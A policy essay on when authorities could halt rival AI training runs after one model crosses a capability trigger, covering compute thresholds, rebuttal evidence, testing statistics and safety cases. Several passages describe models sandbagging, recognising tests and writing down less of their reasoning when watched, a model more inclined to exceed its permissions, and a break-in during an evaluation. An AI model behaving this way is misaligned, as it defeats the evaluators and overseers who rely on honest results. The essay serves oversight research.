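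When a developer notifies the European Commission, it can contest the classification by arguing that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics, but it must supply the evidence. The Commission asks for benchmark results, which can be forecasts based on how performance improves with scale. It also strongly advises developers to describe anything else that bears on capability, such as the model's architecture, its training data and methods, and the tools it is expected to use. B's developer would have most of this halfway through its run, so the EU guidelines are a useful starting point for rebutting a halt without testing the finished model.

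Their standard of proof would be harder to adopt in a halting rule. The Commission will consider whether the developer's arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. This seems to require serious doubt about the presumption rather than proof that it is wrong, although Article 52 says the developer must "demonstrate" that the model does not present systemic risks. B has a 70% chance of being safe, so there would be serious doubt before its developer submitted anything. A halting rule would therefore need a stricter standard, such as the earlier limit of about a 2% chance of danger.

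The Commission does not accept safeguards as a rebuttal. A developer that calls its model capable but well protected has conceded the capability, and its safeguards count only towards meeting its duties. This is sensible when the developer can keep training whether or not its rebuttal succeeds. Under a halt, the same rule would keep B stopped even if nobody could steal or misuse its model. A halting rule should therefore also let a developer resume under conditions, as the anti-NGF companies did.

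The EU's test also differs in that it moves with the industry. The Commission says the threshold for high-impact capabilities will change over time, because the Act compares each model with the most advanced ones. A developer could rebut the EU presumption by showing that its model is well behind the leaders, even if the same model would have caused alarm two years earlier. That comparison would be the wrong test after a crossing, because A's model reached a fixed level of danger, and B's model is no safer if a third company has built a more capable one.

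The developer's duties continue while it contests the classification. Before rejecting the developer's arguments, the Commission must send it a draft decision and hear its reply. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when the developer learns of the decision. The developer must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially, for example if it won with a modest training plan and then extends the run.

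No attempt to rebut the EU presumption seems to have become public by late 2026. This is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because the arguments would contain trade secrets and neither side would have much reason to publish them. The Commission has to keep a public list of models with systemic risk, but a model whose developer rebutted the presumption would simply be absent from it. Developers may also see little point in trying, since they can keep training even if the presumption stands, and a company that advertises its model as one of the best in the world can't easily tell a regulator that it isn't. B's developer would have far more to gain from contesting a halt, so the lack of known rebuttals in Europe is weak evidence about how often companies would contest one.

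### A treaty draft that could pause a class of runs

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want to prevent anyone from building AI that is smarter than people at every cognitive task until it can be done safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a treaty to do this, led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, require governments to submit runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP for review, and leave smaller runs alone.

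The ban works like an irrebuttable presumption. A developer cannot lift it by showing that its own model is harmless, although the treaty's technical body could authorise exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. The ban also applies before any model crosses a trigger. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but they say nobody can confidently predict a new model's capabilities before training it. They set the limit low because nobody knows how large a run must be to be dangerous. DeepSeek-V3, a model near the state of the art in August 2025, used about three times the limit.

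There is a good case for refusing to hear rebuttals in this setting. The United States and China would have little reason to trust each other's evidence about a half-trained model, and a numerical limit is harder to dispute than a judgement of capability. Scher and colleagues compare their limit with the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. A national authority that can inspect companies on its own territory depends less on trust, so it has a weaker justification for ignoring rebuttals from B's developer.

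The provision for runs under review is closer to halting one run because of another. Before a run begins, its government would have to provide the training code, supervised access to the data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve the run in writing, although the draft's commentary describes this band as needing "reporting but not approval". The technical body could then ask for checkpoints during training. If monitoring revealed worrying capabilities, it could pause that run or a "class of training runs" until it considered them safe to continue.

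The phrase "class of training runs" would allow one model's results to stop other people's work, as step 3 of Alaga and Schuett's scheme does. But the training article does not define a class, set a standard of proof, give a halted developer a way to show that its run differs from the others, or limit how long a pause can last. If A, B and C were all small enough for review, the technical body could stop B and C the day after A's result, and the article does not specify what evidence C's developer would need to resume.

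A web version of the same text, *Article IV*, protects developers slightly more. If the reviewing body does not respond within 30 days, the run is approved, although the body can extend the period any number of times and governments can appeal against excessive delays. This rule applies to runs that have not started. If an authority applied it to B, a run with a 30% chance of being dangerous could go ahead because of a paperwork backlog.

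The draft's time limit on emergency changes would suit a halt better. The head of the technical body could change the compute limits immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the treaty's executive council approved it. This resembles the renewable one-month halt considered earlier, which would let a national authority stop B and C on limited evidence as soon as it learned of A's crossing.

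### The pause on gain-of-function research

The United States has already tried halting a category of research because of what it might produce. Gain-of-function experiments give an organism new or stronger abilities, sometimes to learn how a virus might become more dangerous in nature. In October 2014 the government stopped new funding for projects that it could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or better at spreading through the air among mammals. It also asked researchers already doing this work to pause voluntarily, whoever funded them.

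The decision followed several accidents in federal laboratories that summer. Workers at one had mishandled anthrax, and staff at another had found forgotten vials of smallpox. Neither incident involved a gain-of-function experiment, but they showed that mistakes happen even in well-run laboratories. Officials worried about the consequences of a similar mistake with a virus that researchers had deliberately made more contagious.

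The head of a funding agency could make an exception for work urgently needed to protect public health or national security. When the pause ended in December 2017, Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health, said that it had stopped 21 projects and that ten had since received exceptions, five on influenza and five on MERS. The other 11 had no exception after more than three years.

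Under the formal test, an agency could grant a project an exception because the public needed the results, even if the experiment was as risky as before. The need for the research makes a wrongful halt more harmful, but it isn't evidence of whether the project is dangerous. The ten exceptions therefore can't show how many of the 21 projects were harmless, though they do show that a broad category can include work that the same government considers urgent. If B's developer were training a model to find and repair flaws in hospital software, an AI authority might want a similar exception, provided the developer could keep the model away from attackers.

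Officials defined the category by what an experiment was likely to produce, which is a better guide to danger than its size or budget. They could do this because researchers describe their planned experiments in grant applications. AI companies do not generally send an authority a detailed plan before each run. Without such plans, the authority would have to rely on something it can observe from outside, such as compute.

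The pause also depended on federal money. Foreign and privately funded laboratories could ignore the request to stop. AI developers mostly use private money, so an AI halt would need a legal order. The government took three years, a long time for a stopgap, to replace the pause with a review of individual projects before funding. If the comparison holds, halting a whole category of runs is most useful as a temporary measure while an authority sets up something more precise.

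### The case for comparing runs by compute

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, gives several reasons for using compute to decide which models need scrutiny. Training requires it, officials can measure it objectively, and developers can estimate it before training and verify it afterwards. A high threshold also exempts small companies and university researchers. Compute is also somewhat related to ability. As training compute grows, a model's errors in predicting text fall along a fairly smooth curve, and its practical capabilities tend to improve too, but much less predictably.

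Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, go further and argue that compute, rather than capability evaluations, should trigger a pause. They say that evaluations find only the dangers somebody thought to test for, whereas a limit on compute also guards against unknown ones. This is a fair argument for caution with very large runs in general. It gives less support to halting B because of A, since A's crossing concerns one known capability that a test detected.

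In spring 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that models from two developers could complete the same simulated attack on a network. The two results came within weeks of each other. This is better evidence for Alaga and Schuett's expectation about similar models than anything in their own paper. Both models faced the same attack, so a difference in difficulty between tests can't explain the match.

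The two results are still not nearly enough to estimate p. Leading developers rarely publish how much compute their newest models used, so the results do not show that the models were comparable in the sense the rule requires. Both results are successes, and to learn how often comparable models share a capability, an authority would also need to count the models of similar size that failed the same attack.

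The time between comparable runs may matter more than how closely they match. If rivals tend to reach a capability within weeks of each other, an authority that copied the FDA and waited six months for a second case would act far too late. But the short gap also weakens the case for a long halt, because once two companies have the capability, stopping a third prevents less harm than stopping the second would have, although every extra copy still gives thieves another target.

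### The case against using compute alone

In September 2024 California's governor asked a group of academics to advise on AI policy, and they concluded that training compute "should not be used alone" to decide whom a law covers. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, give five reasons:

- Models that handle different kinds of data, such as text and images, need very different amounts of compute.
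- Better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given result.
- Compute is a poor predictor of risk because it ignores how companies distribute a model and how people use it.
- Developers increasingly spend compute on running a model, for example by letting it reason for longer, which does not count as training.
- Techniques such as distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's outputs, make it hard to say how much compute went into the result.

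Two of these matter little here. B, C and D could all produce language models, as A did, so the first would not arise. The third concerns harm after release, while the presumption is about what a model can do. The other three are serious because each could let a small run match a large one. D's developer could get close to A's result by using a better algorithm, training on the outputs of A's model, or giving a smaller model much more computing time to answer.

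It is possible to put a rough number on the effect of better algorithms. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research estimating that improvements in language-model algorithms are worth a doubling of compute every nine months. If that rate held, a run using C FLOP would get as much out of its compute as one that used

C × 2^(t/9)

Algorithmic progress takes about 30 months to make up for a tenfold difference in compute. A run of D's size that started 30 months after A's would therefore produce a model about as capable as A's, on average, with a tenth of the compute. D is training at the same time as A, so its developer would need methods about 30 months ahead of A's to match it, which is unlikely but not impossible.

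An authority that compares runs with A's should therefore keep lowering the compute level that counts as comparable. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than before. Scher and colleagues make the same point about their own limit in the 2026 conference version of their paper, where they expect models trained at that scale to be more capable, perhaps much more capable, by the time any treaty took effect.

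Runs of the same size can also differ in how their developers use the compute. In post-training, which follows the main training stage, a developer trains the model further on narrower goals, such as following instructions or solving programming problems. This usually takes much less compute but can add a lot of capability. B and C might each use 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, with one developer spending the last few percent training its model to find software flaws and the other training its model to tutor schoolchildren. Scher and colleagues partly address this problem by setting a separate, lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training.

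Bommasani and colleagues conclude that compute may work best as an easy-to-apply first filter for finding developers that deserve a closer look. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends the same, and *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) adds that compute alone should not determine which safety measures a model needs. All three would accept a compute threshold as a reason to notify an authority or evaluate a model, but their conclusions do not support a long halt based on compute alone.

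A defender of the presumption could reply that it does not rely on compute alone, because it applies only after A's model crosses the trigger. The crossing shows that a run of that size, using A's methods, was large enough to reach the trigger. But it is much weaker evidence about runs that used other methods, such as C, just as one drug's effects are weak evidence about the effects of the same dose of a drug with a different mechanism.

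### Making the developer explain the difference

An authority could presume that a run is dangerous based on the compute it uses, and let the developer rebut that presumption by describing its training methods. A halt would give the developer a strong reason to do so.

Suppose the authority knows that one of B and C used A's method, but not which. In the earlier example, the probability of danger was 30% for the run with A's method and 5% for the other, so the authority should assign 17.5% to each. Under the earlier illustrative costs, halting is the best choice above about 7.3%, so both runs stop. If C's developer then proves that its method is different, C's probability of danger falls to 5%, where a pause for testing is better than an indefinite halt. B's probability rises to 30%, even though its developer has disclosed nothing. When several runs are comparable, each developer with reassuring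 evidence has a reason to disclose it, and the authority can draw conclusions about those that disclose nothing.

This only works if the authority can check what developers tell it. Developers will also worry that their methods might reach competitors, so they may prefer to halt a run rather than disclose them. The MIRI draft would let officials inspect code and data at the training site, require a log of who had looked at what, and forbid inspectors to take storage devices away. Rules like these would make it harder for developers to justify withholding information.

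### What could rebut the presumption halfway through a run

B's developer cannot test a finished model that does not exist yet, but it could offer three other kinds of evidence.

The first is an account of the compute, which could disprove one of the facts that triggered the presumption. The authority may have overestimated B's compute by assuming that every chip in a data centre was used for a single run. Records of chip use could correct this, but the developer might leave out a second run elsewhere. A study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, treats checking a declared amount of compute and checking for undeclared runs as separate problems. B's developer could also promise to stop early, at a tenth of A's compute. B would then be the same size as D but not necessarily as safe, because B uses A's method and D may not.

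The developer could also show how it designed the training. If A's model learned to attack networks by practising on thousands of simulated ones, and B's training plan contains nothing similar, the authority should lower its estimate by an amount that depends on the capability. Removing virology papers from the training data may leave a real gap in the model's knowledge of viruses, but skill at breaking into software overlaps heavily with skill at writing it, which almost every developer wants its model to have. The developer also has to keep to the design it described. The MIRI draft would have officials approve a set of small changes in advance and require the developer to report any it made, which would stop B's developer from adding attack training after the authority let the run proceed.

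The third kind of evidence is a forecast. The developer trains several small models with B's method, measures how well each does, and extends the trend to B's full size. Such forecasts work well for errors in predicting text but can fail badly for particular skills. The smaller models in the GPT-3 family scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems, and performance then rose sharply at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. A forecast based on the smaller models would have wrongly predicted that the larger ones could not do arithmetic.

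Some researchers think that sudden jumps like this are partly an effect of marking answers right or wrong, since a model can get closer to correct answers without getting any more of them right. If so, B's developer should forecast partial progress, such as how many steps of a network attack each small model completes. A flat line at zero complete attacks would be poor evidence of safety, because a model one step from success would score zero, as would a model far from it.

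A's developer may have saved checkpoints throughout its run, and testing them would show roughly when the capability appeared. If A's model could already attack networks after 40% of its training, B might have the capability now, and letting it run a little longer would be a bad idea. If the capability appeared only near the end, a half-finished B is less worrying. The results would also help the authority decide how small a run can be and still count as comparable, but only as a rough guide, because a half-trained large model differs from a fully trained smaller one.

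Different kinds of evidence can together justify pausing a run to test it, even when one kind alone would not. In the earlier example, the results from B's smaller models were three times as probable if B was safe as if it was dangerous, which reduced its probability of danger from 30% to 12.5%. If its training records were also three times as probable if B was safe, the probability would fall to about 4.5%, low enough for a pause and a test to be better than halting outright. For B to resume without any test, the combined evidence would have to be about 85 times as probable if B was safe, and even four independent pieces of this strength would reach only 81. The pieces probably wouldn't be independent, because if the developer had overlooked some attack material in its training data, both the records and the small models would make B look safer than it was.

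So even if developers can rebut the presumption with evidence other than tests, a run like B will usually still need a test, unless the developer has much stronger evidence than forecasts and records. Allowing other evidence is more useful for runs that look more dangerous than they are when judged by compute alone.

### Three runs under three presumptions

Suppose that A, B and C each use 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and D uses a tenth of that.

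| | Run B | Run C | Run D |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU presumption | Duties, no halt | Duties, no halt | Duties, no halt |
| MIRI treaty draft | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Presumption after A's crossing | Halted, then tested if the rebuttal is good enough | Halted, then tested once its method is known | Not covered |

The two fixed thresholds treat all three runs alike because each run is above both. Neither threshold depends on A's result. This is an advantage for D, which a rule based on similarity to A would miss, but it also means the thresholds will cover more and more harmless runs as ordinary models grow.

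After A's crossing, the presumption supports halting B, as the earlier cost comparison did. B's developer then has to produce evidence quickly, and the authority has to decide quickly. A workable timetable might give the developer two weeks to respond, as the EU does for notifications, and end the halt after 30 days unless the authority renews it with reasons. If the authority can't decide in that time, testing B would be safer than letting it resume automatically.

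The presumption is harsher on C than the evidence justifies, at least at first, because C stops on the same day as B when the evidence supports only a pause for testing. If C's developer explains its method within days and the authority believes the explanation, the mistake does little harm. If the developer refuses, or the authority has nobody who can read training code, C could stay halted for as long as B only because of its size.

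This rule lets D continue, which is the right result if its probability of danger really is 0.1%. The authority should still have a way to halt it. Under the EU's Act, the Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, using criteria that include benchmark results and the size of the training data. An AI authority could have a similar power over runs too small for the presumption, but it would bear the burden of proof and need specific evidence, such as a sign that D's developer had trained on the outputs of A's model.

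## Requiring a passed test before a run resumes

Most developers that try to rebut a presumption would need a test anyway, and the testing rule requires one from the start. Under this rule, the authority does not have to weigh training records and forecasts, but it does have to know how strong a passed test is as evidence.

### From notice to resumption

No authority is known to have applied this procedure to rival companies, so the steps below are only one workable version. Suppose A's model crosses the trigger for cyberattacks, and the authority treats run C as comparable, though it uses a different training method with the same compute.

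The authority first tells C's developer which capability A's model has, which test revealed it and roughly how much compute A used. It should leave out how A's developer trained the model, since that is a trade secret and might show others how to reproduce the capability. Sending the notice through an authority also avoids a direct agreement between rivals, which would worry antitrust lawyers.

C's developer then stops changing the weights and saves a checkpoint. It gives the authority a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one number in it. Evaluators can later use the hash to confirm that training resumed from the checkpoint they tested. Confirming that training has stopped is harder. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a company can get around almost any restriction on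 AI research by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored computers. He wants companies to report regularly how they use their compute, and outside auditors to verify the reports. Those records would help show whether C's training had stopped.

The freeze should allow small experiments. In August 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer while it used smaller-scale training and evaluations to study how its models behaved and whether its safeguards worked. A ban on all training would have prevented it from collecting the evidence it wanted before restarting.

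Evaluators then need enough access to C's checkpoint to run it thousands of times, give it tools, and train a copy of it further. Asking it questions is not enough, because a model may do badly on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging, or may have the relevant knowledge but handle the test's format poorly. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from a forecasting group, suggests that training a model on the tested tasks would probably expose sandbagging. If a few hours of training turn C's model into a capable attacker, the model should fail, because a thief could do the same with stolen weights.

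The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US bill proposed by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal in 2025, would give evaluators this kind of access. It would require developers to hand over weights, code and training data on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. It would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so it would cover B and C, at 1.2 × 10^26 each, but not D. But the bill ties testing to a model's release, and a thief could steal the weights long before then.

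The test has to be safe. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes training frontier models without live internet access, while teams of the company's strongest models try to break out so that engineers can find the gaps. Testing C's model for hacking skill requires at least as much isolation, because the break-in at Hugging Face happened during a similar evaluation. Evaluators should also test the model without any training that makes it refuse harmful requests, since a thief could probably undo that training.

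If C's model passes, its developer resumes from the hashed checkpoint. If it fails, the developer can return to an earlier checkpoint or change the training plan, and ask for another test. The authority should count every result, not just the best one. A dangerous model with a 20% chance of passing one test has a 67% chance of passing at least one of five, if the results are independent.

A pass also needs an end date. C's developer might be allowed to train only until it has used an agreed amount of further compute or changed its methods, after which it would need another test. Full examinations are slow, so it would make sense to run quick automated tests in between. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes a similar combination of automated tests and deeper reviews, which OpenAI adopted for models it updates often without retraining from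 scratch. The rule itself also needs an expiry date, as the diabetes-drug trials showed.

### Who could run the tests

C's developer has the staff, computers and model needed to run the test, but it also wants to pass. Government institutes are the obvious alternative. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists AI safety institutes or similar bodies in the UK, the US, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. It proposes a treaty under which a network of these institutes would oversee audits of every developer above a compute threshold and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The audits would cover security and management as well as the model. The proposals it reviews set thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, so even D, at 1.2 × 10^25, would need approval under all of them.

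Private testers could also do the testing. The Frontier Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would have a new official license independent assessors, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". That standard would be hard to meet for C, which has a 5% chance of being dangerous and may be months from completion. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, expects any strong standalone AI bill to struggle even in the new Congress, because the president can veto it.

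For now, outside testers mostly depend on invitations. AI Futures reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced models, has had employee-level access at Anthropic, and that many companies have begun sharing information with it for a report on frontier risk. However, METR's report doesn't quantify the risk, and an authority would need at least a rough estimate to decide about C.

The industry may also set up its own tester. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to found a joint standards body by early 2027, according to *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* by the newsletter writer thezvi. It could write one test for everyone, which would make results comparable. But if those three companies also controlled who passed, they could decide when a fourth company was allowed to train.

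Any of these testers could run out of capacity, because a single crossing may stop many runs on the same day. If it stops six, and the only qualified team needs two weeks for each, the last developer waits 12 weeks and the average wait is seven. The team should test C before B, even if B is more suspicious, because by the earlier cost comparison a pass would be enough to release C but not B.

The authority has to decide in advance what happens if no tester is available. Releasing runs automatically after a deadline would let a dangerous run continue because of a staff shortage. Keeping them frozen would delay developers because of a shortage they didn't cause, and the authority would have little reason to fix it. A reasonable compromise is to let the developer run the agreed tests while an outside observer watches and keeps the records. The results would be weaker evidence than an independent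 test, so passing should allow training only as far as the next checkpoint.

AI systems could do some of the auditing. AI Futures notes that a company can wipe an AI auditor's memory after an inspection, which would help protect trade secrets. But an auditor built from a similar model might overlook the same things as the model it examines.

### What a pass proves

A pass makes danger less likely, and Bayes' rule shows by how much. With p, a and b again standing for the probability of danger, the false-alarm rate and the miss rate, the probability of danger after a pass is

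pb / (pb + (1 − p)(1 − a))

The calculation is easier to follow with 1,000 runs like C, using the earlier values of 5% for p, 10% for a and 20% for b.

| | Passes | Fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Safe | 855 | 95 | 950 |
| Total | 865 | 135 | 1,000 |

Ten of the 865 models that pass are dangerous, which is the earlier figure of about 1.2%. This is below the 2% limit, so C can resume if its model passes. Of the 135 models that fail, 95 are harmless. A failed test justifies keeping C halted, but it would be wrong to announce that C's model is dangerous, because there is a 70% chance that it isn't.

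The decision to release C depends heavily on the miss rate. If dangerous models passed more than about 34% of the time, a pass would leave C above the 2% limit. Evaluators rarely know the miss rate of a real test, since measuring it requires models known to have the capability. A's model is one, so its developer could train some copies to hide what they can do, and evaluators could then see how many they caught without being told which copies those were.

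A second test helps only if it catches dangerous models that the first one missed. If the two tests' errors are unrelated, two of the 50 dangerous models pass both, along with about 770 safe ones, and the chance that a model that passed both is dangerous falls to 0.3%. But if the ten dangerous models that passed the first test did so because they recognised it as a test, they may all recognise the second one too. The chance would then be 1.3%, slightly worse than after one test, because the second test would have removed some safe models and no dangerous ones.

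Part of the miss rate comes from the number of attempts. Suppose C's model tries to break into a simulated network n times and never succeeds. If its true success rate were q, the probability of n failures in a row would be (1 − q)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with the results:

(1 − q)^n = 0.05, so q ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean attempts, evaluators can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 1%. At a rate of 1%, a thief who ran the model 1,000 times could still expect about ten successful attacks. Evaluators would need about 300,000 clean attempts to be equally confident that such a thief had no more than a 1% chance of succeeding even once.

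The trigger should therefore specify a success rate. If the trigger is success in at least 5% of attempts, 60 clean attempts are enough, but no practical number would be enough if the trigger were any chance of success.

The attempts also have to be independent, and they often won't be. If a model that fails once on a network nearly always fails there again, thirty attempts on each of ten networks provide little more evidence than one attempt on each. The upper limit on its success rate across networks would then be about 26%, not the 1% that 300 independent attempts would give. The rule also doesn't cover conditions the evaluators didn't try, such as better tools or a more skilled human operator.

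### A pass halfway through training

The calculation for C assumed that its checkpoint already had whatever dangerous capability the finished model would have, which is too optimistic for a half-finished run. Suppose ten of the 50 dangerous runs in every 1,000 have the capability at the halfway point and the other 40 acquire it later. A test can detect the capability only in those ten. About 893 models pass: two that are already dangerous, 36 that will become dangerous and 855 that never will. A run that passes therefore has a 4.3% chance of ending up dangerous, only slightly lower than the 5% chance before the test.

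So a pass at the halfway point cannot justify finishing the run, but it may justify continuing for a while. Suppose the authority plans four more tests, the last on the finished model, and the late cases are spread evenly between them. The chance that C's model is dangerous now or will become dangerous before the next test is about 1.2%, so C can continue to that test but not beyond it.

Repeated tests also make it more likely that a safe run will be halted. With a 10% false-alarm rate, a safe run has only a 59% chance of passing all five. The authority could raise that chance to about 95% by halting a run only if its model also failed a second, independent test. But a dangerous model would then get through a stage by passing either test, and the miss rate at each stage would rise from 20% to 36%. That is too high for a pass to release C, even on the optimistic assumption that the capability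 is already there to find. Better tests would solve this problem, whereas repeating poor ones does not.

Alaga and Schuett suggest that the bar for resuming should be higher than the bar for pausing. This makes sense here because a model keeps improving after it passes. Suppose the trigger is success in 8% of attacks, the success rate doubles with every two weeks of training, and the authority tests every four weeks. A model at 2% today would reach 8% by its next test, so anything above 2% is too high to resume. With weekly tests, the limit could be about 5.7%. A developer could therefore get a higher limit by agreeing to more frequent tests. No margin is completely safe, though, because some skills appear suddenly.

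A's own model needs to pass by a margin for another reason. Its developer knows which test it failed and may have trained it to behave differently on that test, so a narrow pass the second time would be weak evidence.

Further training can also make a model worse in ways its predecessor's test results would not predict. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because the model was less honest about its actions and more inclined to exceed its permissions than GPT-6 Astra, according to the Wall Street Journal interview that thezvi quotes. OpenAI hopes to put the same base model through further reinforcement learning. Each version this produces will need its own test results, whether or not the previous one passed.

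### How far to trust today's tests

Evaluators don't claim that their tests can certify a model as safe. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that evaluations cannot currently "act as a 'certification' function". They add that small changes to the wording of a task can substantially change a model's score, and that nobody can list in advance every dangerous capability worth testing. An incomplete list is a smaller problem for the testing rule than for general approval of a model, because evaluators already know from A's crossing what to look for.

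They also report an argument by the researcher Righetti about how policymakers should read the results. A model that cannot answer hard biology questions probably cannot help a beginner make a weapon, but a model that can answer them may not be able to help either, since laboratory work takes more than knowledge. Such tests would therefore miss few dangerous models but raise many false alarms. Righetti would prefer conclusive tests, such as a randomised trial of whether beginners with access to the model could complete the work. A trial would be much more convincing than a quiz but also much slower, and every comparable run would have to wait for it.

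Tests can also miss failures that appear only in long use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a good example of a company stopping, testing and resuming. OpenAI had trained a model to work on tasks for long periods, and its employees discovered only by using the model that the existing tests had missed some failures. The company withdrew access, used the failures to write new tests, improved its monitoring and then restored limited access.

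A model's ability to recognise tests is harder to deal with. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) says Astra could tell it was being tested around half the time, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told someone was reading it. By her account, the testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Rodriguez is a podcast host summarising other people's findings, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

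Suppose a dangerous version of C's model recognised half of all evaluations and always hid its ability when it did. The miss rate would rise from 20% to 60%, and the chance of danger after a pass would be about 3.4%, too high to let C resume. This scenario is close to the worst case, because a model that recognises a hacking test has to fail on purpose over hundreds of attempts, whereas one that recognises a test of its honesty only has to behave well. If the model recognised only some of the hacking tasks, its success on the others would reveal its ability.

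OpenAI recommends that developers track how often models recognise tests and set limits that block further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. An authority could similarly treat a pass as inconclusive whenever the model's rate of recognising tests was above a fixed level. C would then stay halted until someone designed a more realistic test, which might take a long time through no fault of C's developer.

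### What the proposals would accept instead of a pass

Several recent proposals would let a company continue even with a model that has a dangerous capability, provided its safeguards are good enough.

| Proposal | What the developer has to show | Who judges | If the evidence falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaga and Schuett | The model meets a safety threshold stricter than the one that started the pause | Developers, an auditor or a regulator | The pause continues |
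| Scholefield and colleagues | Acceptable audits of the model, security and management | A network of government institutes | The institutes can pause development |
| Amodei | Acceptable risk assessments and test results | Government agencies or licensed testers | The government can block training or release |
| OpenAI's own process | Enough alignment, containment and monitoring for each stage | OpenAI | The model does not advance |
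| Altman and Brockman | Sufficient safeguards at each capability threshold | Not specified | Not specified |

Only Alaga and Schuett's scheme would stop C because of a test on A's model, so an authority that adopted one of the other schemes would have to add a trigger based on other companies' results.

In June, Amodei wanted the government to be able to block or reverse the release of models that failed mandatory tests, according to *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models* (Turan, 2026). By November he wanted it to be able to block internal training too. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes him as asking for a "well-defined administrative process" so that officials do not make arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports the power but doubts that any process can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment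 is so immature. Lifland is probably right about a run like C, where a small change in the assumed miss rate reverses the decision.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, published the essay *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei's. They propose a series of capability thresholds and would require a company to prove that its safeguards are sufficient before going beyond each one. The first threshold would concern monitorability, meaning how reliably people or other systems can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Monitorability would show that the developer had a good chance of noticing if C's model tried to attack networks, but not that the model was unable to do so.

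They would define the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of eight, and lower is better. Perplexity has an advantage over compute for deciding which runs are comparable, because it would reveal whether D's developer had matched A's general ability with a tenth of the compute. But two models can have the same perplexity when only one has been trained to attack networks. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the measure is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. It also notes that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code.

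### Safety cases for training

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The operator of a nuclear plant, for example, might have to argue that the reactor will shut down safely if its pumps fail. C's developer would have to argue that training up to the next checkpoint is unlikely to cause serious harm. The developer could support this claim with a passed test and with evidence that nobody could steal the model and that the model could not reach outside systems if the test was wrong.

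Containment can change the decision even if it provides no evidence about capability. If it prevented nine-tenths of the harm from a missed danger, that harm would fall from 50 times the harm of a wrongful halt to five times. The simple threshold for halting would then rise from about 2% to about 17%, which would put C, at 5%, well below the threshold and leave B, at 30%, above it.

Containment is most likely to fail when the model is most capable, because a model that can break into hardened networks also has the best chance of breaking out of its own. OpenAI says the Hugging Face incident showed why it should not rely on containment alone, and it now also monitors most internal uses of its frontier models. A safety case for C would need evidence that the containment held against a model with A's abilities, and A's developer may be the only company that can supply such a model.

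OpenAI has begun to apply the idea to its own training. In its September 2026 guidelines for reinforcement learning, it called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that AI developers will struggle to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, according to The Indian Express. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could advance to its next stage. Reviewers inside the company may well be competent, but they have a conflict of interest because they are judging their employer's most expensive projects.

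It is also unclear how strong a safety case should be. AI Futures gives the example of a limit of 1% existential risk per company per month, which, if constant, adds up to about 11% per company over a year. It also points out that American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Tests alone could not establish a standard close to that, because by the rule of three it would take about three billion trials without a failure. A developer would need a good theory of why its model behaves as it does, which AI research largely lacks.

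### The case for limiting compute instead

Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, a post on AI Futures' blog, that safety cases are currently the wrong tool for slowing AI. Westover criticizes a scheme in which a company must convince outside auditors before it deploys a model, and must halt development if it can't.

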